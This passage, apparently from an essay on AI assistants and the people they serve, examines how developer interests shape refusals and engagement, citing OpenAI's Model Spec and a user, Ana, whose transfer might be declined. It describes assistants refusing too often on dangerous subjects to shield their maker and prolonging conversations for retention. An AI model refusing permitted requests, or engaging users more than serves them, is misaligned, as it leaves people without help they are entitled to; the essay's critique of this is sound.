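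A developer's commercial interest can look like concern for the user, whether it favors refusing a request or prolonging a conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec lists three goals for the company's models, and one is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A model that declines to name a shop that sells rope may protect the user, but it also protects OpenAI from a lawsuit. A wrongly refused user usually just closes the window, while harm to a user may lead to lawsuits and news coverage. A company that counted only its own costs would therefore refuse too often on dangerous subjects. On companionship, the commercial incentive is to engage too much. Anderson and colleagues point out that firms that earn money from usage and retention gain from more conversation, even when the person would be better off with less.

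OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing revenue for the company. In one example, a user on the free plan is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade, and the assistant should say that the free plan may still suit them. This is good evidence of concern for users, because it costs OpenAI a sale. But the rule applies to the model, and the people who choose its defaults and training targets still work for a business. An outsider could look for more cases in which protecting users loses the company money. An assistant's concern for users' savings is hard to believe if it questions every large payment except those to its own maker.

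The user may also be unable to find out why the assistant turned her down. Both companies publish far more about their rules than most human advisers do, but in a given conversation OpenAI's models may be following confidential instructions that they should neither confirm nor deny having, and the user doesn't see their full reasoning. The Model Spec tells them not to apply such instructions in a way that misleads her, but makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed policy on dangerous information can itself contain dangerous information, but that is a poor reason to hide a rule that exists only to protect the person asking. If the assistant declines Ana's transfer, it might doubt the firm, her state of mind or the bank's legal position. She would need to know which before she could offer evidence about the firm,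 talk to someone in the morning about her state of mind, or take the legal question to an ombudsman.
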